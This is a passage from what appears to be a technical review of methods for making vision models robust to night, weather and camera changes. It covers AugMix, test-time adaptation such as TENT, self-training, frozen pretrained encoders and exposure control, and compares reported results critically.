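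Pathology has a similar problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that most grouped images more clearly by medical centre than by biological class. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive often used for training, belongs to a single type of cancer. A model that can recognise a site's staining can therefore identify the cancer type without using features of the tumour.

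Developers can reduce the problem by choosing images so that each diagnosis makes up the same share of images from every scanner, as in the middle row of the table. They should also test on images from a hospital or camera left out of training. Where balanced data are not available, changing the training procedure may help. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a model to ignore the direction from which the X-rays passed through the chest, and this model did better than a standard one on images from outside hospitals.

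### Labelling what people can't see

Collected images still need labels, but annotators may not see the objects in darkness or fog. Sakaridis and colleagues report that BDD100K's annotators labelled night images the same way as daytime ones, which led to errors.

ACDC's clear-day photographs came from a second drive along each route, matched to the first by GPS. Annotators first labelled the bad-weather image alone and left unclear pixels blank. They then filled in the blanks and corrected mistakes using the clear-day photograph and the video. The pixels that changed between the two rounds form a mask of the unreadable areas.

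A clear image of the same place helps annotators label fixed features in a foggy image, such as the edge of the pavement, but not people and cars, which may have moved. For those, annotators have to rely on neighbouring video frames, where a person may be easier to see, for example under a lamp. The two images are also never taken from exactly the same position, so *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the method, asked annotators to leave an unlabelled strip around uncertain outlines.

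Annotators can use other sensors to label what the camera missed. In *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (2018), they used thermal images as a guide when reflections on a wet road hid the vehicles. Lidar is less useful for this. In *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset with several sensors, the lidar points were insufficient for labelling objects in bad weather, so the annotators worked on the camera images. They recorded uncertainty about what an object was separately from uncertainty about where one object ended and the next began.

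Developers need both a label for each person and a note on whether the person is visible. A model can't learn to find a person from pixels that would look the same without one, so it may be better to leave those pixels out of training. A test for a self-driving car should still count the hidden pedestrian, because the car can hit someone its camera can't see.

### Adding fog and rain by formula

A developer who lacks real foggy images can apply the fog equation to clear photographs. This requires the distance from the camera to the point shown in each pixel, a chosen visibility, and an estimate of the fog's brightness and colour. The original labels still fit because nothing in the scene moves.

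Errors in any of these inputs show in the result. Mohamed and Huang found that older programs took distances from lidar, which doesn't reach the sky or far buildings, so the sky and those buildings could stay clear while fog hid the street. Some programs also gave the fog a blue or green tint. Rain is harder to add than fog. Lenhard and colleagues criticise programs that draw streaks over a finished photograph, because the streaks ignore the scene's lighting and depth. Adding weather by formula also leaves the traffic unchanged, so the image shows the heavier traffic of a clear day.

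Mohamed and Huang built a program that adds fog to images, estimates distance from the image and keeps the fog grey. They showed 22 people 20 pairs of images, and in 93% of the comparisons people found its fog more realistic than an older program's. The added realism didn't help detectors, which reached similar scores whether they trained on the new program's fog or the older one's before training on real fog.

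The main experiment used 270,000 clear images from Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector on the clear images, one on versions with artificial fog that reduced visibility to 150 metres, and one on versions with artificial fog at visibilities from 50 to 300 metres. The detectors trained with fog did better on artificial fog. On 1,140 images of real fog, the clear-weather detector had a mean average precision of 6.5%, compared with 6.3% and 5.9% for the other two. All three scores are very low, partly because the real images came from a different region and camera.

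Mohamed and Huang then continued training the two fog detectors on real fog. These detectors reached 24.5% and 24.9%, below the 25.5% of a detector trained only on the real fog images. Raising the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to ten times its usual value turned this loss into a gain of up to 1.2 points. The gain is weak evidence for artificial fog because they compared learning rates on only about 170 test images, so the best result may partly reflect chance. They also list no detector trained first on clear Waymo images, so the extra street scenes may have helped more than the fog.

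### Rendering scenes in a simulator

A simulator can render the same scene under the conditions in every cell of the table and label each pixel exactly. It needs 3D models of streets, vehicles and plants, and it must simulate light, weather and the camera convincingly. Lenhard and colleagues had to adjust the raindrops' appearance separately for each sequence, and their images don't include drops on the lens.

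Synthetic images only help if they are realistic enough. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reconstructed real driving scenes in 3D and ran a trained driving model on the rendered versions. The model's perception was only slightly worse than on the real recordings. This suggests that rendered images can be realistic enough for a trained model to interpret, but it doesn't show that training on them improves the model.

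Lenhard and colleagues trained drone detectors on 140,038 rendered images without bad weather and 7,800 real ones, then added their 55,187 images with seasons and weather to the training data. On one set of real images, the addition raised the average precision of seven detectors by 10.4 to 14.1 percentage points, although they missed about as many drones as before. On another set, the share of missed drones fell from 9.8% to 5.4% on average.

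The paper's summary says that the new images reduce both missed drones and false alarms, but the results are mixed. On the second set, the share of detections that were false rose for six of the seven detectors, from an average of 2.6% to 4.6%. The detectors may simply have become more likely to report a drone, and lowering the score threshold might have had a similar effect.

Adding images also increases the amount of training, so Lenhard and colleagues tested variety separately by replacing some of the older rendered images with the same number of new ones. This helped mainly on their own recordings, made with fixed cameras in summer and winter, and brought no consistent benefit on public datasets. They conclude that weather images should supplement general ones instead of replacing them. The results don't show whether the weather images help in bad weather, because the real test sets contained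 hardly any visible rain, snow or fog.

### Editing and generating images with a learned model

A generative model learns from many examples how night or rain changes a picture, and then edits a clear image or produces a new video. It can add reflections and lamp glare that a simple formula leaves out, but it can also change things it should preserve. If it turns a distant cyclist into a bush and the old label stays, a detector trained on that image learns to report cyclists where there are none. *AutoAWG* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a weather generator from the car maker Xiaomi and describes a trade-off between convincing weather and labels that remain valid. The generator gives objects important for safety extra protection from editing.

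The developers of these generators report good results. *FrozenDrive* (2026) used text descriptions to turn ordinary images from the driving dataset nuScenes into night and rain scenes, and kept the labels. A driving model trained with these scenes detected objects better and planned its path more accurately at night and in rain than models trained with competing methods. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* used a simulator to replay the same drive in clear and bad weather, trained a generator on the resulting pairs and applied it to real clear images. After training on the clear and generated images but no real bad-weather ones, REIN had a mean intersection over union of 78.57% on ACDC's bad-weather test images. The paper describes this as an improvement on the pretrained network.

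Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, point out that earlier comparisons were often unfair because a detector trained first on generated images and then on real ones, for twice as long as the detector it was compared with. On nuScenes, doubling the training time raised the mean average precision from 34.5% to 38.4% with real images alone. With the same doubled time, detectors that also used images from four earlier generators did no better, and in some cases clearly worse, scoring between 35.4% and 38.1%.

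Zeng and colleagues are independent of most of the generators they criticise, but they are promoting their own, which inserts vehicles and other objects into real videos. Adding 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones raised the score from 34.5% to 36.1% with normal training time, but only from 38.4% to 38.7% with double the time. At a higher image resolution, the gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4. Pasting the objects in without the generative model provided much of the benefit at first, a gain of 4.0 points. The experiment tested added objects, so it provides little evidence about generated weather.

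Fully independent tests of generated night or rain images are hard to find. *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls data generation "a central pillar" of training for self-driving cars, but this describes how widely developers use it rather than how well it works. A car maker can run its own test by training two detectors for the same number of steps, one on real images alone and one with generated fog images added, and comparing them on images of real fog. It will therefore need some real fog images, even if the rest are generated.

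## Training procedures that reduce sensitivity to conditions

Even a careful collection plan leaves few or no images for some combinations of light, weather and camera. Training can make up for part of this shortage. Developers can alter the training images, use unlabelled images of the new conditions, let the model adjust while it runs, or start from a large network already trained on a vast number of images.

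### AugMix

Augmentation alters training examples, but not their labels, so that the model encounters more variation. A tilted picture of a cyclist, for example, keeps the label "cyclist". *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant way to make image models robust to corruptions. SpecAugment applies the same idea to speech.

A model can memorise an alteration that it meets too often. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites experiments in which training with Gaussian noise improved results on that noise but worsened them on fog and low contrast. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this by making the alterations as varied as possible. For each training picture, their program does the following:

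1. It picks one to three edits at random, such as rotating the picture or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them one after another. It does this three times, starting from the original each time.
2. It averages the three edited pictures pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to 1.
3. It mixes the average with the original in a random proportion m.

The result is

mixed picture = m × original + (1 − m) × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃)

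where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the edited pictures and w₁, w₂ and w₃ their weights. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in the original and 40, 120 and 200 in the edited pictures. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 96, and with m = 0.6 the final value is about 98. A long chain of edits can make a picture unrecognisable, but the mixing keeps it close to the original.

The program makes two such mixtures of every picture, and the model predicts a label for all three versions. The training procedure then minimises

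error on the original + λ × disagreement between the three predictions

where λ sets the weight of the second term. To measure disagreement, it averages the three predictions and calculates how far each one is from the average, using a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 in the original but 0.6 and 0.3 in the mixtures, and there is only one other class, the divergence is 0.14. If it gives 0.9 every time, the divergence is zero.

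Although Hendrycks and colleagues left out edits that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness, ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean pictures fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. They also added the parts of the method one by one on CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with pictures only 32 pixels wide. Most of the gain there came from the variety of edits, as random chains of edits reduced the error rate from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the penalty for disagreement reduced it to 14.7%, and adding mixing reduced it to 11.2%.

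These were record results in 2019, and later methods have surpassed them. Developers also need to choose edits carefully, because some change the correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a colour change that turns a picture of one kind of bird into a picture of another.

### Similarity between training edits and test corruptions

A test can be unfair even when its corruptions are left out of training, because the edits used in training may resemble them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained models with geometric edits such as shifts, overlaying several edited copies of each training image. These models did much better on motion blur than a model trained without the edits, although none had trained on blur. Overlaid shifted copies look like a blurred picture. Colour edits did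 not produce a similar improvement on motion blur.

Mintun and colleagues then measured how similar an edit is to a corruption. They applied each to 100 pictures, ran the pictures through a trained network and averaged the change in the network's last hidden layer. Edits with similar effects produce similar changes. The distance between a training method and a corruption is

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

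where f(a) is the average change caused by one sampled edit, f̄(c) is the average change caused by the corruption, and the minimum is over 100,000 samples of the method's edits. They trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic edits and compared each distance with the model's error. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so the more similar the closest edit, the lower the error tended to be. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

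Mintun and colleagues measure the distance from a test corruption to the closest training edit instead of the average one, because a few similar examples can be enough to make a model robust to that corruption. When they trained models on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A developer can therefore cover many rare conditions in one training run, each with a small share of the images.

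If gains depend on the similarity between training edits and test corruptions, they should shrink when the two look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark with ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for a model with standard training. The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50. AutoAugment uses an automatic search to choose edits, Patch Gaussian adds noise to random squares, and DeepAugment uses another network to distort pictures.

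| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The augmentation methods AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On a new benchmark of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. AugMix's benefit also varied widely by corruption, reducing the error from 68.6% to 43.2% on one kind of noise but only from 76.7% to 76.4% on a pattern of dark sparkles. The new benchmark is probably not just harder, because five other models, whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, did not do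 consistently worse on it.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity between training edits and test images may also explain why researchers disagree about whether training with artificial changes improves accuracy under natural ones, but they did not test real conditions. Their explanation fits ImageNet-ES, where strong artificial changes failed to improve accuracy on photographs taken with different camera settings. Developers should choose edits that resemble what their cameras record and reserve a few dissimilar corruptions for a final test.

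### Self-training with unlabelled images

Domain adaptation adjusts a model to new conditions using unlabelled images, such as the thousands of night images a car maker may have. One approach trains a second network to tell day from night using the model's internal features, while the model learns to make its day and night features indistinguishable. According to *Pseudolabel guided pixels contrast for domain adaptive semantic segmentation* (2025), self-training has become the dominant approach because it is more stable and performs better.

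Self-training starts with a model that has learned from labelled daytime images. The developer makes two copies, a teacher and a student. The teacher assigns each pixel of a night image to the most probable class, such as road or person, and the software keeps this pseudo-label if the teacher's confidence is above a threshold. *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives the student's training objective as the sum of two losses:

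total loss = loss on labelled day images + loss on pseudo-labelled night images

In many versions, the student model is given a heavily altered copy of an image and trained to match the teacher model's output on an easier, lightly altered copy.

After each step, the software moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

With α = 0.999, the teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way toward the student's at each update, so one bad batch of images hardly affects the teacher. *UniDA3D* (2026) applies this procedure to detectors that combine images from several cameras, and draws each batch of unlabelled images from one randomly chosen extreme condition.

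ACDC scores achieved without labels rose from 45.7% in 2021 to 73.0% in 2026. The adaptation procedure accounts for only part of this improvement, because newer methods also use stronger networks.

The main weakness of teacher-student self-training is that the teacher can be confident and wrong. Suppose 1,000 pixels show people in dark clothes, and the student trains only on labels that the teacher assigns with a confidence above 0.9. The teacher labels 300 pixels "person" and 200 "road" above that threshold, so 40% of the student's 500 labels are wrong. The student becomes more likely to label dark coats as road, and so does the teacher, because it averages the student's parameters. Some of the pixels the teacher was unsure about now pass the threshold as "road" too. The teacher's average confidence rises along with its errors, so a developer can't use confidence to detect the problem.

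Raising the confidence threshold removes some wrong labels, but *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that a student model trained only on confident pixels learns from a small part of the new domain. At night, those pixels are likely to show lit roads and sky rather than people in the shadows.

Several recent methods correct the teacher's labels with Segment Anything (SAM), a large model that outlines objects without naming them. *Fieldable Low-Light Multi-Task Perception via Foundation-Model-Assisted Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives every pixel inside an outline the class that the teacher chose most often there. If the teacher labelled 60% of a pedestrian's pixels "person" and 40% "road", this corrects the 40%. If it labelled only 40% "person" and 60% "road", the correct labels are changed to "road" too. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain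 Adaptation* changes the labels only if all the selected pixels inside the outline have the same label.

A large model can also replace the teacher. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses SAM 3, a newer Segment Anything model, to label bad-weather recordings in advance, and reports a substantial improvement in YOLOv8, a fast detector trained on those labels. Because the labels are made before training, the detector's errors can't affect them, but any errors SAM 3 makes in rain or darkness remain in the training data.

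Developers also have to decide whether to train one model for all conditions or a specialist for each. Using labelled images, Leta and colleagues found that an encoder shared across all conditions did up to 12.0 points better at night than one specialised in night images. Fog, rain and snow influenced the shared training more than night did, so what the encoder learned in bad weather evidently helped it at night.

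### Recomputing batch normalisation

A car can encounter conditions for which its maker had no images, so some methods adjust the model during use. The simplest of these methods changes only a few of the model's stored numbers.

Each layer of an image network computes many channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to particular patterns, such as vertical edges. Many networks then apply batch normalisation to each channel:

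output = γ × (x − mean) / standard deviation + β

The network learns γ and β during training. The mean and standard deviation come from the training images, and the network normally keeps using those values after training.

Suppose the edge channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 by day, but a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 at night. A pedestrian's outline at night produces a value of 0.15. With the day statistics, the normalised value is (0.15 − 0.5) / 0.2 = −1.75, which later layers treat as an unusually weak edge. With the night statistics, it is (0.15 − 0.1) / 0.05 = +1.0, a fairly strong edge. Software can compute the night statistics from unlabelled images in a fraction of a second, and nothing else in the network has to change.

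Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used ImageNet-C to test models after recalculating their batch normalization statistics from the corrupted images. They argue that the usual test, which doesn't allow this adaptation, is too strict, because a car in a hailstorm or a dirty camera used for quality control records many similar images in a row. Recalculating the statistics reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2% and improved all 25 standard models they tested.

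With few images, the new statistics are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues combine them with the old ones:

mean = N / (N + n) × training mean + n / (N + n) × new mean

Here n is the number of new images and N sets how much weight the training statistics keep. Schneider and colleagues combine the variances in the same way. With N = 16 and eight night images, the edge channel's mean becomes 0.37 and its standard deviation 0.17, so the pedestrian's outline gets a value of about −1.3, which is still too low but closer to +1.0 than before. In the experiment, adapting with even one image reduced the mean corruption error to 71.4%. When the researchers ignored the training statistics, they needed about eight images to beat the unadapted model and 16 to 32 to get nearly the full benefit.

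The benefit of replacing stored normalisation statistics disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The error score of the smaller of two such networks went from 51.7% to 51.6%, while the larger network's worsened from 45.7% to 47.3%. Many newer networks use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately, so they have no stored statistics to replace.

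### TENT

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and also adjusted γ and β. Without labels, their method can't measure the model's errors, so it reduces the uncertainty of the predictions instead. It measures this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p × log(p)

where the sum is over all classes and p is the probability of each. A prediction of 60% "pedestrian" and 40% "background" has an entropy of 0.67, while one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. For each batch of images, TENT recomputes the normalisation statistics, makes its predictions and then changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy. These make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. The change takes effect from the next batch.

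On ImageNet-C, TENT reduced ResNet-50's average error rate to 44.0% without increasing the error on the original images. Recomputing the statistics alone gave 49.9%, and a leading robust training method of the time gave 50.2%. On the strongest corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with TENT, so recomputing the statistics provided nearly 90% of TENT's improvement.

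Lowering the entropy of a model's predictions, as TENT does, only helps if the model's best guess is usually right. Wang and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. It got 71.3% wrong before TENT and 79.8% wrong afterwards, because TENT made it more confident in answers that were mostly wrong. A model trained on labelled handwritten digits and unlabelled house numbers together got 38.7% wrong.

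TENT's good results also depend on favorable batches. Niu, Wu and colleagues identified situations in which it can fail or make performance worse in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023).

One problem is a batch that mixes conditions, because its statistics are wrong for all of them. If half the images come from day and half from night, the edge channel in the example has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. The night-time pedestrian's outline then gets a value of −0.6 instead of +1.0, and an average daytime edge gets +0.8 instead of 0. A car that drives in and out of tunnels on a sunny day could produce such batches.

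Small batches make the statistics unreliable. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested newer methods on a stream of images whose corruption changes gradually. The paper's own method was right 25.6% of the time with batches of four images and 6.5% with batches of two. With single images, all methods of this type were close to random guessing. The paper suggests collecting images until they fill a batch. A car camera could do that in about a second, but the images would show nearly the same scene.

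The order of the images matters for a similar reason. On a motorway, a camera may record hundreds of frames with cars and no pedestrians. If a channel responds strongly to cars, that response becomes the average in the new statistics, and normalisation removes part of the evidence for a car. *ADVMEM* (2025) reports that existing methods perform poorly on such streams and proposes testing them on sequences from object-tracking videos.

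In the worst case, the model assigns every image to the same class. This brings the entropy close to zero, which is TENT's objective, but makes the model useless. Niu and colleagues found that a few images with very large effects on the parameters can trigger this collapse. Their method excludes images with high entropy, looks for parameter values at which small changes do little harm, and restores the original parameters if the average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse. They also found that networks with layer normalisation or group normalisation, which don't depend on the rest of the batch, are more stable but can still collapse.

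Much of this research still uses small artificial benchmarks. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) examines failures of test-time adaptation with one model on CIFAR-10-C. The paper lists among its limitations that it did not test abrupt changes between corruptions. A car's camera faces a similarly abrupt change in lighting when the car enters a tunnel.

### Large pretrained encoders

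Developers can also start from an encoder that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images, such as Meta's DINOv2 or DINOv3, which learned without labels. They can freeze the encoder, keeping its parameters fixed, and train only the parts that turn its features into labels, boxes or a driving route. Freezing need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a frozen encoder matched the best earlier system on ADE20k, a standard set of everyday scenes, with a mean intersection over union of 63.0%.

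Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, tested whether a frozen encoder makes driving software less sensitive to appearance. To separate the effect of the weather from that of the road layout, they describe a scene as a combination of appearance A and geometry G:

P(A, G) = P(A | G) × P(G)

The navdream benchmark changes only the appearance of driving scenes. It uses 2,304 real scenes, each redrawn by the image generator Flux in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, motion blur and a toy-like computer rendering. The roads, the traffic and the route that the human driver took stay the same, so any drop in performance should come from the change in appearance.

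Wang and colleagues tested three planners, programs that turn camera images into a route for the next four seconds. They compared three versions of each: the usual one, one also trained on five of the ten styles, and one with a frozen DINOv3 encoder but no extra styles. For two planners, LTF and GTRS-Dense, the usual version was the published model, unchanged. The score, out of 100, combines progress and comfort with penalties for errors such as collisions and leaving the road. The table compares scores on the original images with scores on the five styles that no planner had trained on.

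| Planner | Version | Original images | Unseen styles | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | usual | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% |
| LTF | five styles added | 85.2 | 81.9 | 3.8% |
| LTF | frozen DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | usual | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | five styles added | 86.6 | 82.0 | 5.3% |
| DiffusionDrive | frozen DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | usual | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% |
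| GTRS-Dense | five styles added | 87.9 | 85.2 | 3.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | frozen DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 0.7% |

Freezing the encoder improved performance on unseen styles. With a smaller version of DINOv3, LTF scored 86.4 on the original images whether or not the encoder was frozen. On the unseen styles, it scored 84.5 with the frozen encoder but 79.9 when Wang and colleagues trained the encoder along with the planner. Further training on ordinary driving images apparently overwrote some of the features that made the encoder robust.

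The evidence doesn't yet support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their method solves the problem of changed appearance and that research can move on to unfamiliar road layouts. The ten styles include neither night nor fog. The generator starts from a clear photograph, so its images of heavy rain may keep details that a real camera would have lost. The planners proposed routes but did not drive them, so small errors could not build up. The DINOv3 encoder is also far larger than the ones it replaced, which may explain part of the gain.

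REIN adapts a frozen encoder such as DINOv2 by training a small number of added parameters. When trained without bad-weather or night images, it did about as well on real images in rain and snow as in clear weather, but scored about 20 points lower at night. Adding such images to its training recovered only about a fifth of that loss. Pretraining therefore seems to handle much of the change in appearance, but darkness also removes information that no encoder can restore.

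*DinoRADE* (2026), which combines radar with DINOv3's image features, reports that the image features improve detection especially in good weather. Pretrained encoders can also be weaker on unfamiliar kinds of images. *DINO Soars* (2026) found that a version of DINOv3 linked to text did worse on aerial and satellite images than on ordinary photographs. The model responded well to shapes common in ordinary photographs but poorly to low vegetation seen from above.

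### Gains and costs

The gains come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods. The costs are easier to compare.

| Method | Performance in ordinary conditions | Extra computation | Predictability in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.5 points better on ImageNet | Three versions of each picture in training, none in use | Model stays fixed |
| Self-training | Depends on the quality of the pseudo-labels | Teacher and student in training, none in use | Model stays fixed |
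| New normalisation statistics | Little change if batches are large and varied | Small, in use | Answer depends on the other images in the batch |
| TENT | No loss on ImageNet | One additional training step per batch, in use | Parameters keep changing |
| Frozen DINOv3 | Between 0.1 points worse and 1.2 points better on navdream's original images | A larger network for every image, in use | Model stays fixed |

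More augmentation can reduce accuracy on clean pictures. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with training on pictures redrawn in other artistic styles, the mean corruption error fell further, from 68.4% to 64.9%, but the error on clean pictures rose from 22.4% to 25.2%, which is higher than with standard training. The vision system in a car that drives mostly in good weather could therefore make more mistakes overall.

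Some methods work well together. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, AugMix alone lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error by 11.4 points, and new normalisation statistics alone lowered it by 14.5. Using both lowered it by 25.7 points, almost the sum of the two. Other combinations bring no further improvement, as happened with the networks pretrained on Instagram pictures.

For a safety-critical system, predictability may matter more than a few points of accuracy. If a car maker uses TENT, which updates the model's parameters during use, each car soon runs different parameters from the ones the maker tested, and the same image can produce different answers depending on which images came before it. Self-training avoids this because the developer can finish the adaptation and test the new model on labelled night images before installing it.

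When conditions are stable, developers can compute batch normalisation statistics once and then fix them. A pathology laboratory with a new scanner could compute them from several hundred slides and test the adjusted model before using it for diagnosis. The slides should include the usual mix of healthy and diseased tissue, or the statistics will be biased. A car maker could do the same for a new camera, but a single set of statistics can't suit both day and night.

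## Improving the input: exposure control, image restoration and additional sensors

When the camera has not recorded a pedestrian's outline, developers have to change what the model receives. They can choose better camera settings, restore the image with software, or add other kinds of sensors. Better settings and additional sensors supply new information about the scene, while restoration software can use only the degraded recording and what it learned from other images.

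### Automatic exposure and Lens

Automatic exposure measures the brightness of the frame and adjusts the camera until the average is a medium grey. An object much darker or brighter than its surroundings can therefore be badly exposed. Suppose white paper that reflects 80% of the light fills nearly the whole frame, and a small picture on it reflects 20%. The camera sets the exposure for the paper, and the picture comes out two stops darker than it would if it filled the frame. Many cameras reduce the problem by measuring several areas of the frame separately.

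Camera makers also tune automatic exposure for human viewers, and a classifier may do better with other settings. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, propose a method called Lens, which uses the classifier's confidence to choose. The camera photographs a scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and the classifier labels every photograph. Lens then selects

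best setting = argmaxₚ [ max꜀ P(c | xₚ) ]

where xₚ is the photograph taken with setting p and P(c | xₚ) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. If one photograph yields "bus" with a probability of 0.45 and another yields "tram" with 0.80, the answer is "tram". The method needs no labels or retraining, but an overconfident classifier can lead it to the wrong photograph, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge.

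The screen in ImageNet-ES produced its own light, so a second dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses objects that only reflect it. It contains 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures printed on plastic banners, each taken under six lighting conditions with 27 manual settings and five automatic shots. Averaged over 12 classifiers, accuracy was 34.2% with automatic exposure and 59.8% with Lens. An ideal choice of setting would have reached 77.3%, counting a picture as correct if the classifier got it right with any of the 27 manual settings.

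However, a single fixed setting, chosen in hindsight, reached 58.3%. Most of Lens's advantage on this dataset therefore came from the poor results of automatic exposure, and choosing a setting for each picture added little. Choosing for each picture mattered more on ImageNet-ES, where Lens reached 85.6% and the fixed setting reached 73.4%.

The 27 exposures take 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 33 metres. The 18 fastest take only 0.16 seconds, in which the car travels about 2 metres. ResNet-18, a small classifier, was equally accurate on ImageNet-ES when limited to these faster settings, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES-Diverse fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, probably because the printed pictures needed longer exposures.

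### New photographs of the same pictures

Yuan and colleagues checked whether Lens keeps its advantage when someone else takes the photographs. They chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random and photographed them in four new set-ups, with small or large prints and a wide or zoomed-in view, under five levels of light. The table gives average accuracy for the same 12 classifiers.

| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Ideal choice |
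|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released dataset, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

Automatic exposure scored slightly higher than Lens in all four new set-ups. With only 20 pictures, differences of one or two points mean little, so the two methods are best treated as equal there. The averages also combine gains for some classifiers with losses for others. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest classifier, gained 2 to 9 points from Lens in every new set-up, while DINOv2-g, the largest, lost 4 to 5.

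The photographs taken with automatic exposure in the released dataset look darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the camera may have set its exposure for the white surroundings, as in the example above. But in their first set-up the picture also covered only a small part of a white page, and automatic exposure did much better. Their explanation therefore works only if the two cameras measure brightness differently. Print quality, focus and lighting may also have differed. The original uncropped photographs could help settle the question, but they are not public.

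An ideal choice would still score 8 to 25 points higher than automatic exposure in the new set-ups, so better control of the camera could help a lot. Some of that gain is luck, because a classifier with 27 attempts has more chances to hit on the right label. Luck plays a much larger part in a pilot test with scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, where automatic exposure scored 62.5%, Lens 51.4% and the ideal choice 97.9%. The ideal choice had 288 settings to choose from, and the scoring accepted any of 118 labels for the dog, 12 for the cars and 3 for the frog. Picking one of the 1,000 possible labels at random for every photograph would score about 88% on the measure used for the ideal choice.

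### Exposure and object pose

A robot arm needs to know an object's position and orientation, together called its pose, before it can grip the object. For *SenseShift6D*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025) recorded six household objects with a camera that measures colour and depth, varying the lamps' brightness and the camera's exposure time, signal amplification and mode for calculating depth. They measured the error in a predicted pose as the average distance between the object's surface in that pose and its true position. The score is the share of scenes in which this error stays below a limit, averaged over limits of up to 10% of the object's diameter.

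Three pretrained models scored about 66% with the default settings. Choosing the best setting for each scene would have added 16.2 percentage points, compared with only 0.9 for the best fixed setting. No single setting suited all the objects and light levels.

Han and colleagues also tested a selector that could work in practice. It compares the surface implied by the predicted pose with the surface the depth sensor measured, and picks the setting for which the two agree best. The selector achieved 71% to 90% of the ideal gain for three models trained on these six objects, but only 6% to 41% for the pretrained models. One likely reason is that a cylindrical tin has the same shape whichever way its label faces, so the depth measurement can't reveal an error in its rotation.

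Training on images with varied settings also improved accuracy. With automatic exposure, the GDRNPP model improved from 81.3% to 93.8%, but the ZebraPose model improved only from 83.8% to 84.9%.

Each scene contained one motionless object against a plain background, so the camera could try many settings while the scene stayed the same. A car camera would have to try them on successive frames, and the car might enter a tunnel before the camera found a good setting for the entrance.

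### Restored images

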